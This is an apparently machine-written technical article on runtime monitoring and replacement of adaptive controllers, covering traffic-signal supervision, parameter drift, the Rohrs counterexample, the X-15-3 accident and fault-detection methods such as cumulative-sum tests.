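# Runtime monitoring and replacement of adaptive controllers

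## The controller, its supervisor and the replacement cycle

A controller is a device or program that steers a technical system towards a goal, such as a steady room temperature or short queues at a road junction. Engineers have traditionally worked out a controller's rule in advance and kept it fixed. Many newer controllers change their own settings during operation or are trained rather than designed, and some of their faults appear only in use. Runtime supervision adds a second layer above such a controller to catch those faults, keep the system safe and, where necessary, switch to another controller. The methods come from control engineering, machine learning and Organic Computing, a largely German research programme on technical systems that adapt and reorganise themselves.

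### A traffic light that no longer suits its traffic

Fixed-time control is the oldest way to run the signals at a junction. *Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) describes how a traffic engineer uses past traffic counts to set the order and length of the green phases and the length of the whole cycle. The lights then repeat that cycle regardless of the traffic that arrives. Junctions commonly have several such plans, such as one for the night and one for the morning peak, and a clock switches between them.

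The junction and its traffic are the *plant*, the physical or technical system under control. The cabinet that sets the lamps is the controller. *Feedback* is the use of measurements from the plant to choose the next action. A fixed-time signal has no feedback, but a traffic-actuated signal has detectors that register approaching vehicles, and its controller lengthens or shortens a green phase according to conditions that an engineer wrote beforehand. Those conditions never change by themselves, so feedback alone does not make a controller adaptive.

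Traffic counts on the Südtangente, an arterial road in Karlsruhe, show commuter peaks on working days, an earlier evening peak on Fridays and no pronounced peak on Saturdays. A weekly timetable of plans can cover these patterns. It would not have covered the drop in traffic during the football World Cup match between Germany and England on the afternoon of Sunday 27 June 2010. Accidents and bad weather are even harder to plan for. Fixed plans also get worse over the years as traffic shifts, and the regular reviews needed to update them are slow and costly.

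A small calculation shows how little it takes. A widely used approximation by the traffic researcher Webster gives the cycle length with the lowest average delay:

C = (1.5 L + 5) / (1 − B)

L is the number of seconds lost in each cycle to changing phases. B is the sum, over all phases, of the traffic arriving for each phase divided by the traffic that could pass if its light stayed green. Prothmann's example has two phases, each with 600 vehicles an hour out of a possible 1,800, and 10 lost seconds, which makes the best cycle 60 seconds. If, in a hypothetical extension of this example, both flows grow to 700, the best cycle becomes 90 seconds. Webster's companion formula for delay gives about 22 seconds per vehicle before the growth. After the growth, it gives about 45 seconds with the old plan and about 35 with the new cycle. The formula overstates delay near saturation, so 45 is probably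 too high. Even so, under the old plan, a one-sixth rise in traffic takes the wait much of the way to double, although no part of the junction has broken.

An *adaptive controller* changes its own parameters or rules using data gathered in operation. An example is a traffic signal that measures flows and recalculates its cycle every hour. A *learned controller* is produced by training, such as a neural network trained on simulated traffic until it picks good signal phases. A learned controller is also adaptive if it keeps training at the roadside, but not if the network is frozen after the initial training.

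The *operating controller* is the controller normally in charge, and the *supervisor* is the layer above it that monitors it and can overrule, alter or replace it. Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer (2015), in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, explain this division of labour with a room heater. An ordinary control loop reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The supervised version keeps that loop and adds a second one above it, which reads the same sensor, compares the situation with the user's goal and adjusts the lower loop when they differ. If the upper layer fails, the lower loop still heats the room but regulates the temperature less well.

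### Self-adjustment, switching and replacement

"Adaptation" can refer to three quite different changes, and the risks differ with them.

*Self-adjustment* takes place inside the operating controller. For example, an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and an adaptive autopilot adjusts the numbers in its control rule to match. The rule keeps the form the engineer gave it.

In *switching*, the supervisor chooses among existing controllers. The clock that loads the night plan is a crude supervisor of this kind. In the more careful Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more complex one before the plant leaves its safe operating range. Engineers can test every controller in the set beforehand, so the remaining problems are when to switch and how the switch itself affects the plant.

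*Replacement* installs a controller, or a single rule, that did not exist when the system went into service. It therefore has to be tested while the plant is running, usually under some pressure because something has gone wrong.

*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes self-adaptation from evolution and treats replacement as part of evolution. Self-adaptation keeps a system working within its operational domain, the conditions for which its engineers built it. An anomaly outside that domain, or a new goal, requires evolution, which people carry out today. The paper proposes an "evolutionary engine" that would try out changed versions of the system in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) until one met the new conditions. The engine could fetch new components from catalogues that software companies would fill. In *From Self-Adaptation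 to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), the engine also assesses the range of conditions each candidate architecture can cover, and an added layer lets human experts guide the process. The 2022 paper is useful for its distinction between adaptation and evolution, but it presents the engine as a vision, illustrated with a future city's traffic, and offers no evidence that the engine would work.

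In real systems, the distinction between adjusting a controller's parameters and replacing the controller is not always clear. In Prothmann's experiments, a supervisor creates new signal plans for a junction that differ from the old ones only in cycle length and phase durations. This counts as replacement, though it resembles parameter adjustment, because an outside layer produced the plan and no junction had ever run it. The search is deliberately limited to these changes. A traffic engineer sets the minimum green times and the clearing times between conflicting streams, and every plan the search can produce respects them, so no plan can give crossing streams green at the same time. Prothmann considers letting the search rewrite the signal's logic as well, but judges this probably infeasible in practice for safety reasons. Such limits guarantee that a plan is valid, but a valid plan can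 still jam the junction.

### The observer/controller architecture

Organic Computing got its name at a workshop of the German computer science society in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on it from 2005 to 2011. In *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) sum up its approach in the motto "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" They see the merit of an organic system in its faster return to acceptable performance after a disturbance. Contrary to a common expectation, it need not outperform a conventional system in normal conditions. They also do not want full autonomy, because a human user must be able to step in.

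The field's standard design for a supervisor is the generic observer/controller architecture. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006) proposed it in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* to leave a system free to organise itself while still allowing a reaction when its overall behaviour takes an unexpected turn. The name can confuse newcomers because "controller" refers to the deciding half of the supervisor, and the "System under Observation and Control" beneath it includes both the plant and the operating controller.

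The observer works through five steps:

1. It monitors, which at this stage only means sampling measurements at a set rate and storing them in a log. At the junction these are vehicle counts.
2. It preprocesses the log, smoothing out noise and deriving quantities such as vehicles per hour.
3. It analyses the current state. For a junction the key figure is average delay, which detectors cannot measure directly and the observer has to estimate.
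4. It predicts how the situation will develop, from the recent trend or from similar days in the past.
5. It aggregates the results into a short list of numbers, the situation parameters, and passes them to the deciding half.

Prothmann tried estimating traffic flow from the last two signal cycles and from the last ten. The ten-cycle estimate showed changes in demand later, but it was steadier because random clusters of cars distorted it less. He chose ten cycles and left out prediction to keep the observer simple.

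The deciding half has two levels. Level 1 stores rules that each link a type of situation to an action, such as a range of traffic flows to a signal plan. It picks a rule that fits the current situation parameters, applies the action and monitors the result. If the expected average delay was 25 seconds and the observer reports 40 (invented figures), Level 1 corrects the rule's expected delay and gives the rule less weight in the next selection. Level 2 creates rules by proposing new actions, testing them on a simulation model of the plant and passing the best to Level 1. In the traffic system, an evolutionary search generates the proposed actions.

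The work is split between two levels partly because of speed. Looking up a stored rule is nearly instantaneous, while a search may take minutes, and the junction must keep operating in the meantime. When no stored rule fits a situation, Level 1 can immediately apply the rule for the most similar known situation, even if it is second-best, while Level 2 searches for a better one. The other reason is that most of the plans a search tries are bad. Prothmann expects that random signal plans on a real junction would drastically increase delays in the vast majority of cases, whereas in a simulation they only use computing time.

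The store of rules also serves as a memory. Anytime Learning, an earlier robotics method, likewise uses a simulation model to search for better strategies while the robot works, but it overwrites the active strategy whenever it finds one. When old conditions return, the robot has to relearn how to handle them.

The weak point is that a simulation simplifies, so the best plan in the model may not be the best on the road. This difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real plant is called the *reality gap*. Level 1 can correct for it, but only after the new rule has acted on the plant. The architecture therefore keeps the search's obvious failures off the road but lets through any candidate that does well in simulation and badly outside it. Prothmann's experiments cannot show how often that would happen, because they were all run in simulation, and in some of them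 the same traffic simulator served as both the road and the Level 2 model.

Kantert and colleagues concede that, more generally, nobody can prove such a system will behave well, because it learns its responses without an explicit mathematical model and so has no fixed control law to analyse. The evidence for it has to come from trials. It is therefore even more important that the lower loop can run without its supervisor, as the heater does. Prothmann keeps the traffic signal's built-in safety mechanisms working for the same reason.

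Supervision can also be divided among several supervisors. Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2008), in *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures*, simulated a crossing without traffic lights, where cars that considered only their own progress blocked each other in the middle. They tried a single observer and controller for the whole crossing, and also an observer and controller in each car, which saw only the car's immediate neighbours and made it give way to any that had waited longer. The local supervisors were enough to clear the blockage.

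Autonomic Computing, which IBM launched in the early 2000s for large computer installations, uses a similar loop. An "autonomic manager" monitors a piece of hardware or software, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it. The first two steps correspond roughly to the observer and the last two to the deciding half. Prothmann sees learning as the main difference, since IBM's loop places less emphasis on separating rules scored in use from rules tried out in simulation.

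### The replacement cycle

Replacing a controller at runtime involves six steps: detect the fault, fall back to something safe, generate candidates, test them, install one, and watch it. The times for the junction come from Prothmann's simulations, where a signal cycle lasts at most 120 seconds.

| Step | What happens | Time at the simulated junction |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The monitor turns measurements into an alarm or a score | Flow averaged over ten cycles, so up to 20 minutes of data |
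| Fall back | A trusted controller or a stored rule takes over | At a plan selection; these come 1.2 to 3.6 minutes apart on average |
| Generate | A search proposes candidates | A few minutes, together with testing |
| Test | A simulation model scores each candidate | Within the same few minutes |
| Install | The chosen candidate takes charge of the plant | At a later plan selection |
| Watch | The supervisor compares results with expectations | One to three cycles for a first score, then for as long as the rule is in use |

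A junction tolerates bad control, because a bad plan only delays drivers and the signal's own safeguards prevent the worst outcomes. By contrast, a hypothetical drone receives a command from its controller every 5 milliseconds and tips too far to recover half a second after a fault. Detection and handover must together finish within that half second, or 100 commands, so a search that takes minutes is useless.

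Replacement is possible on such a plant because there is a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that engineers trust to keep the plant safe. It has to take over while the plant is still in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. Detection and handover must therefore finish before the plant leaves this region. Generation and testing can take longer because the drone hovers in the meantime. They can't take indefinitely, though, because a hovering drone drains its battery and a junction on its default plan may build up queues.

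Replacement is slowest when it depends on people. Weyns and colleagues put the release cycles of software organisations today at anything from hours to a few weeks, and a replacement that needs an engineer's approval will fall somewhere in that range. Monitoring can take as long, because some faults appear only on certain kinds of day. If a plan is installed on a Tuesday, for example, a fault triggered by Saturday traffic will not appear until at least that Saturday.

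The steps also overlap. In Prothmann's system, Level 1 may look for a matching rule while Level 2 is still searching for one. If Level 1 finds none, it triggers another search, which would have been unnecessary if the first had finished. When the searches relied on slow traffic simulations, Prothmann had to cut each one short to prevent a backlog.

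## How adaptive and learned controllers fail in operation

An ordinary controller usually fails because something around it breaks, such as a sensor or a valve. An adaptive controller can also fail with every component intact, because its own adjustments have moved it to a harmful setting. The plant's output often looks normal while this happens, so a supervisor that monitors only performance detects the problem late.

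### Parameter drift

The smallest example has a plant with one state x, which the controller should hold at zero:

dx/dt = a x + u + v

Here a is a property of the plant that the engineer does not know, u is the control action and v is a disturbance, such as a steady wind. The controller applies u = −k x, where k is its *gain*, the strength of its reaction to an error. Without wind, x dies away if k is larger than a. As nobody knows a, an adaptive law raises k for as long as an error remains:

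dk/dt = γ x²

This is a gradient law, which changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the parameter multiplies. Here x is both the error and the signal, and γ sets the speed of adaptation.

The usual stability proof combines the error and the gain in one quantity, V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/(2γ), where K is any fixed gain larger than a. Without wind, V changes at the rate −(K − a)x², which is never positive, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. Wind adds the term x v to this rate. When the error is small and the controller seems to be working best, x v can outweigh the other term and make V grow, so the proof no longer holds.

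With a constant wind, x settles near v/(k − a), which is small but never zero. The gain keeps rising at about γv²/(k − a)², which gives

(k − a)³ ≈ (k₀ − a)³ + 3γv²t

where k₀ is the gain at the start. Take invented values of a = 1, v = 1, γ = 10 and k₀ = 3. The error falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.07 after 100 seconds, while the gain climbs from 3 to about 15. In these equations nothing bad ever follows. On a real plant, a delay of 76 milliseconds between command and action, harmless at the initial gain, makes the loop unstable once k passes 20. The gain gets there after 228 seconds, with the error at its lowest value so far.

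*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes this as wind-up. The adaptive law adds up errors over time, so a lasting disturbance keeps the sum growing. A constant target makes the problem worse because many combinations of parameters produce the same output, and the estimates can drift among them unnoticed. If the target moved, a wrong gain would cause distinctive tracking errors, and a law that can adjust in both directions would correct it.

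### Bursting

Once a drifting gain passes the stability limit, the plant begins to oscillate, which supplies the varied signal that was missing. If the adaptive law can lower its parameters as well as raise them, the large errors may push them back to sensible values. The oscillation then dies out and the drift resumes. Engineers call this *bursting*. An operator sees long quiet periods with short, violent oscillations between them, and can easily blame an outside disturbance because the controller seems to have dealt with it. The law in the example above cannot recover this way because x² is never negative, so k can only rise.

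NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a failure during ground tests of the adaptive control system for the X-15, an American rocket plane. Slack in the mechanical linkage kept small movements from reaching the control surfaces. Because the system had so little motion to react to, its gain drifted above the stable limit. A larger movement then took up the slack, and the controls shook briefly. The engineers slowed the servos to match the actuators and made the gain drop faster, so that it would fall before the shaking grew large enough for a pilot to notice.

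### The Rohrs counterexample

Stability proofs for adaptive controllers depend on assumptions about the plant. For one common family of these controllers, *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists a known delay, known limits on the plant's complexity and a known sign for its response. Real plants have *unmodelled dynamics*, fast effects such as actuator lag that the design model leaves out. The best-known demonstration that these effects can make an adaptive controller unstable is *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), by Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein.

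Their design model is dy/dt = −y + 2u, which engineers write as the transfer function 2/(s + 1). The plant should behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3), whose output is ym. The controller applies u = kr r − ky y, where r is the reference input, and adjusts both gains from the error e = y − ym:

dkr/dt = −e r and dky/dt = e y

On the design model, gains of kr = 1.5 and ky = 1 give a perfect match, and the standard proof guarantees stability. The actual plant has an extra factor:

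2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The part of the plant that the design model omits changes the stability limit, even though it settles about fifteen times faster than the rest and an engineer might reasonably ignore it. With fixed gains, the design model is stable for any positive ky, but the actual plant is stable only for ky below about 17. At that limit, the plant oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or roughly 2.6 cycles per second, because its response at this frequency lags half a cycle behind the command and a correction pushes the wrong way.

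Three inputs were enough to make the output diverge:

- a reference of 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), which puts most of its energy at the critical frequency
- a constant reference of 2, with a disturbance of 0.5 sin(16.1t) on the measured output
- a constant reference of 4.3 with no disturbance

The small-disturbance case is the most worrying for supervision because the output stays close to its target for a long time before it diverges. With a constant reference, the output is correct whenever kr equals ky + 0.5, however large both gains are. The simulation starts almost on that line, with kr at 1.14 and ky at 0.65, and the disturbance pushes the gains along it. Averaging the equations over a cycle gives an initial mean error of only about 0.03 on a target of 2, while ky rises by about 0.07 per second. ky rises faster near the limit, which it reaches after roughly 80 seconds.

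### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the standard remedies restricts the adaptive law, and their costs show up in the wind example.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation when the error is small. With a threshold of 0.1, the gain stops growing at 11, well below the limit of 20, but the error stays at 0.1. Choosing the threshold also requires a guess about the wind. If the wind is three times as strong as assumed, the gain grows to 31, which is above the limit.

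*Leakage* pulls the gain back towards zero, for example by subtracting 0.1k from its rate of change. The gain now settles at about 5.3, but the error is 0.23. Even without wind, an error of 0.1 remains because the leak keeps undoing correct learning.

*Projection* confines the controller's parameters to a range fixed in advance. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of plants that includes the Rohrs example, whatever the reference input. Many earlier responses to the Rohrs example held only locally or needed a sufficiently varied reference input. But a bounded output may still oscillate, and the engineer has to know a suitable parameter range beforehand. If damage to the plant moves the required gain outside that range, the controller cannot reach it.

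*Normalisation* divides the rate of adaptation by a term that grows with the signals, such as 1 + x². This prevents large signals from changing the gain too rapidly. It also slows learning after a large upset, when the controller may most need to learn. It does little against slow drift, because x is small during the drift.

Projection looks like the best protection of the four where engineers know the plant well, but all four still require monitoring the parameters themselves.

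### The loss of the third X-15

The third X-15 carried the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system that Honeywell made to keep the aircraft's response the same from thick air to near vacuum, where the control surfaces have almost no effect. The system raised its gains until the control loop showed a small oscillation at the edge of instability, then lowered them enough to keep that oscillation below a set size. It did not use a gradient law to estimate the aircraft's properties.

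The system flew 65 times from December 1961, and the 1971 NASA report found that it performed clearly better during re-entry than the fixed-gain system of the other two aircraft. But it had known faults, and electrical noise and pilot commands could push the gain too low. Large, slow commands could push it too high, because they saturated the electronics and hid the fast oscillation that should have brought the gain down. The gain then rose past the stable limit, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, where it sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one could remove control of the other. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) likewise describes a system that worked at the edge of instability and often produced such self-sustaining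 oscillations, called *limit cycles*.

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch from a B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
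| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, with the control surfaces moving at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

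The joint Air Force and NASA accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread attitude display and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more emphasis on the organisation, faulting management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and both the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the danger. Ground control told him several times that he was in good shape while its data showed problems. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

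After the spin, the adaptive system's limit cycle prevented Adams from pulling out of the dive (NASA, 2015). Barshi and colleagues attribute the structural break-up to the loads from that oscillation. They think Adams would probably have avoided the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. The system may also have made control worse earlier, during the electrical disturbance, because its design allowed a fault to interfere with the pilot's commands. Adaptation did not cause the arcing, the confusing display or the silence from the ground. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it earlier.

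Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its path near peak altitude, spun and developed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the pilot's recovery from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that accounts for the actuators' limits, and the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre.

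The experiment shows that such a fault could defeat the MH-96 and that a better design could survive it. It does not support the paper's broader conclusion that modern controllers would have brought every X-15 flight back safely, because the 80% loss is assumed rather than measured and a simple control loop stands in for a pilot who had conflicting instruments. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and examines how the controller "might have" contributed to the crash.

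### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned controller relies on training data instead of a design model, and the data can similarly fail to match the conditions of operation. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares unmodelled dynamics in adaptive control with unseen data in machine learning. Training fits the controller's outputs to the situations in the data and leaves its outputs elsewhere largely unconstrained. A neural network still produces a command for an unfamiliar input, and the command may look ordinary. Engineers call a change between training and operating conditions *distribution shift*.

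Feedback can make a small shift larger. A poor command moves the plant to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next command is likely to be worse. If a controller had a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step, it would have a 63% chance of leaving them at least once in 100 steps. Checking single commands against recorded data misses this effect because the recording always supplies a familiar next state.

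*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested robots that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, using altered versions of a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position were among the most damaging. The robots had not broken, and people would have regarded the tasks as the same. Because the tests were simulated, they show how narrow the learned skill was rather than how often robots fail in service.

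A visible failure may reveal little about its cause. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the hypothetical case of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Several conditions can also change at once, which makes it hard to decide what to adapt. A supervisor that retrains the grip after every missed grasp would sometimes change a part that was working.

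### Forgetting during continued training

Training a controller on new data to handle distribution shift can damage what it could already do, because the same parameters serve old and new situations. For example, a hypothetical drone controller has a single adjustable weight, which should be 1 when the drone is empty and 2 when it carries a parcel. Each flight moves the weight 5% of the way from its current value towards the right value for that flight. If the weight starts at 1, it reaches 1.95 after 60 flights with parcels, and the next empty flight gets nearly twice the correction it needs.

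Mixing old flights into the training data helps only if the controller measures the load and has enough parameters to respond differently to it. Otherwise, with equal numbers of empty and loaded flights, the single weight settles around 1.5, which suits neither. Prothmann's traffic system largely avoids this problem because changing one stored rule leaves the others unchanged.

Live performance is a misleading guide to whether the drone's controller has kept its earlier skills, because performance improves while the drone carries parcels. The earliest sign of loss is a falling score on recorded cases from the old conditions, which can be measured only if someone kept those cases. Gao and colleagues still treat retaining earlier skills during adaptation as an open challenge.

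### Adaptation that hides a failing component

Successful adaptation can also delay the discovery of a fault. If an actuator loses some of its effect, an adaptive controller sends it larger commands and the plant responds as before. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft's control surface can move 30 degrees and needs 12 degrees to counter a strong gust. If the surface loses 40% of its effectiveness, the controller has to command 20 degrees, and at a 60% loss it has to command all 30. The aircraft's path barely changes until the loss exceeds 60%, when the controller can no longer fully counter the gust.

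Pilots can miss failures in an adaptive controller, as the X-15's record shows. During the 65 flights with the adaptive system, NASA counted two lasting failures that affected the system's performance, and a pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more component failures, none of which had affected performance in flight. NASA presented this as a success for the system's duplicate channels, automatic monitors and adaptive gain, and it was a success for the safety of each flight. Without the inspections, though, the aircraft could have flown again with less redundancy than its crew believed. The system also compensated automatically for changes in trim, such as those from lowering the landing gear, and pilots felt uneasy about losing these familiar cues.

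The sign to look for is rising control effort, either a larger command for the same response or a higher gain than before in the same conditions. The command matters more than the tracking error because it shows how much control reserve is left.

### Signs and time to harm

The time available depends at least as much on the plant as on the fault, so no general figure exists for any of these faults. In the table, only the 17 seconds for the X-15 comes from a real accident. The other figures come from the calculations above and from the hypothetical drone that tips over half a second after a fault. The monitor has to pick the signs of a fault out of noisy measurements, and switching between controllers can itself cause instability.

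| Fault | Earliest observable sign | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter drift | A gain keeps moving while the target and the error stay steady | 228 seconds in the wind example, about 80 seconds in the Rohrs case |
| Bursting | A growing oscillation at a constant target | Likely seconds on a fast plant; one cycle takes 0.4 seconds at the Rohrs plant's stability limit |
| Limit cycle from excessive gain | The gain exceeds its stable limit, then the actuators move at full speed | 17 seconds from limit cycle to break-up on the X-15 |
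| Inputs unlike the training data | Measurements, or combinations of them, outside the training range | As little as half a second for the drone |
| Forgetting | Lower scores on recorded cases from earlier conditions | No harm until those conditions return, perhaps months later |
| Hidden actuator failure | Larger commands for the same response | No visible harm until the reserve is gone, then as fast as the plant loses control |

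## Detecting anomalous behaviour

A monitor is the part of the supervisor that raises the alarm. Its designer has to choose a signal to measure and a rule for deciding when that signal has changed enough to justify an alarm. Making the rule less sensitive reduces false alarms but lengthens the *detection delay*, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm.

### Choosing a signal

No single signal reveals every fault described so far, so practical supervisors combine several.

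| Signal | Faults it reveals | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted violation of a safety rule | Any fault that is pushing the plant towards a limit | Parameter drift and forgetting, until the plant's motion changes |
| Residual | Changes in the plant, including a weakened actuator | Faults inside the controller |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Conditions outside the training data | Parameter drift and forgetting under familiar conditions |
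| Falling performance | Faults that already affect the output | Parameter drift, and actuator failures that adaptation hides |
| The controller's internals | Parameter drift, and uncertainty in a learned controller | Errors on which all parts of the controller agree |

A monitor that predicts safety violations calculates where the plant is heading and raises an alarm if the predicted path breaks a rule, such as a maximum bank angle. The same monitor covers software errors, gusts and badly trained networks because it doesn't need to identify the cause. More elaborate versions check whether the plant is about to leave the recoverable region, or test each command one step ahead. The alarm can come too late, however. In the earlier wind example, the predicted path shows no violation for 228 seconds, until the loop becomes unstable.

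A *residual* is the difference between what a model of the plant predicted and what the sensors measured. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, use one to detect physical damage. They describe the plant as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f

where x is the state, u is the command, A and B describe the known behaviour, and f is everything the model leaves out. The monitor removes the part of the measured motion that Ax + Bu explains and smooths the remainder, which gives a smoothed version of f. A damaged wheel on a cart adds friction, and the friction appears in f. A wrong command does not appear there, because the calculation already includes the command that the plant received. RSimplex therefore needs a separate rule for software faults in the controller, which switches controllers when the state is about to leave a safe envelope. The design assumes that no sensor or actuator fails.

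For the same reason, a residual does not reveal parameter drift. In the wind example, the residual equals the wind throughout, whatever the gain does. However, residuals can reveal an actuator failure that adaptation hides. When commanded to 20 degrees, the weakened control surface described earlier produces the response the model predicts for 12 degrees, and the difference appears in the residual.

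Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs means comparing current measurements with the training data. This can give a warning before the controller makes a mistake, but an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. A drone that has never flown over snow may fly over it well. The monitor can also miss a danger if the controller has forgotten something it learned. The parcel drone described earlier had flown empty before it forgot how, so a monitor built on its original training data raises no alarm on the next empty flight.

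Performance is the easiest signal to explain to an operator, but it is often the last to change. It is also ambiguous, because a rise in waiting time at a junction may come from a bad signal plan or from more traffic. The monitor therefore has to compare measured performance with an estimate of what a good controller would have achieved in the same conditions.

The controller's internals can give the earliest warning of drift, but the speed at which a parameter changes is a misleading measure. In the wind example, the gain rises by 2.5 per second at the start, when the loop is safe, and by only about 0.03 per second as it nears the stability limit of 20. An alarm based on this speed would go off at the start and stop as the danger grew. An alarm set to go off when the gain reaches 15 would do so after 91 seconds, leaving 137 seconds to act. To choose such a threshold, the engineer must know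 roughly where the limit is.

The parameters of a frozen neural network don't change, so its monitor needs another internal signal. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its members tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. *Distillation*, which takes less computation, trains one extra network to copy the original's output on the training data. If the two networks' outputs differ on a new input, the monitor treats this as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Neither method catches an error that every network learned from the data.

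### Fixed thresholds and cumulative sums

The simplest alarm rule compares one measurement with a fixed limit. The rule is easy to check and triggers immediately when there is a large fault. Its false-alarm rate is predictable if the engineer knows the noise distribution and that distribution doesn't change. The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA tested machine-learning pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Current reports that the aircraft kept an older safety system that monitors over 200 limits.

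Small, lasting faults call for a rule with memory. The *cumulative-sum test* adds up evidence over time:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + r − k)

Here r is the latest residual divided by its normal standard deviation, and k is an allowance that the test subtracts at every step. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. If S starts at 0 and k = 0.5, successive values of r of 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 2.1 and 0.9 give S values of 0, 0, 0.9, 2.5 and 2.9. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect.

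In a hypothetical control loop running at 10 Hz, the residuals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 until a fault shifts their mean to 1. S tends to fall by 0.5 per step before the fault and keeps returning to zero, but afterwards it tends to rise by 0.5 per step, so it reaches a threshold of 5 in about ten steps, or one second.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of steps to an alarm:

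N = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

Δ is the average change in S per step, ignoring the floor at zero, and 1.166 corrects for S jumping past the threshold. For h = 5, b is 6.166. Without a fault, Δ is −0.5 and N is (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 steps, so there is a false alarm about every 94 seconds. With the fault, Δ is +0.5 and N is about 10.3 steps.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay |
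|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 8 | 32 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 11.8 | 23.8 hours | 2.4 seconds |

With the cumulative sum, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. A fixed limit on single residuals is much slower to detect the same fault. To keep false alarms to one a day, the limit would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations, and detection would then take 17 minutes on average. The fixed limit is faster only for large faults. A shift of six standard deviations would usually exceed it on the first sample, while the cumulative sum would need two or three samples.

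The delay also depends on the size of the fault. At the threshold of 11.8, a shift of 2 takes 0.8 seconds to detect and a shift of 0.5 takes 17 seconds. A shift smaller than the allowance may go undetected for many minutes.

Siegmund's formula assumes that residuals are independent, but real ones seldom are, because a gust lasts for several samples and a slightly wrong mass in the model biases every prediction during a climb. High values then arrive in runs, which the test adds up as it would a fault. Suppose that neighbouring residuals in the invented loop have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The sum of many such residuals has three times the variance of a sum of independent ones. With a threshold of 11.8, a rough calculation then gives about one false alarm a minute instead of one a day.

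An engineer can correct the test for correlation by subtracting the predictable part of each residual, here half the previous residual. The remainders are independent, but the subtraction also removes half of the fault's lasting shift. With the allowance and threshold reset to give one false alarm a day, the detection delay grows from 2.4 to about 6.5 seconds, because the correlation makes the fault harder to distinguish from noise.

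Correlation also limits the benefit of sampling faster. The hypothetical drone, which can be saved only within half a second of a fault, produces 200 residuals a second. If they were independent, the cumulative sum could detect a shift of one standard deviation in 0.15 seconds with one false alarm a day. But residuals 5 milliseconds apart are likely to be strongly correlated, so the drone's designer should measure the false alarms in recorded flights before relying on that figure.

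### Distances, timed rules and conformal thresholds

Some faults show only in the relation between signals. A *multivariate distance test* compares a whole set of measurements with a cloud of normal data. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

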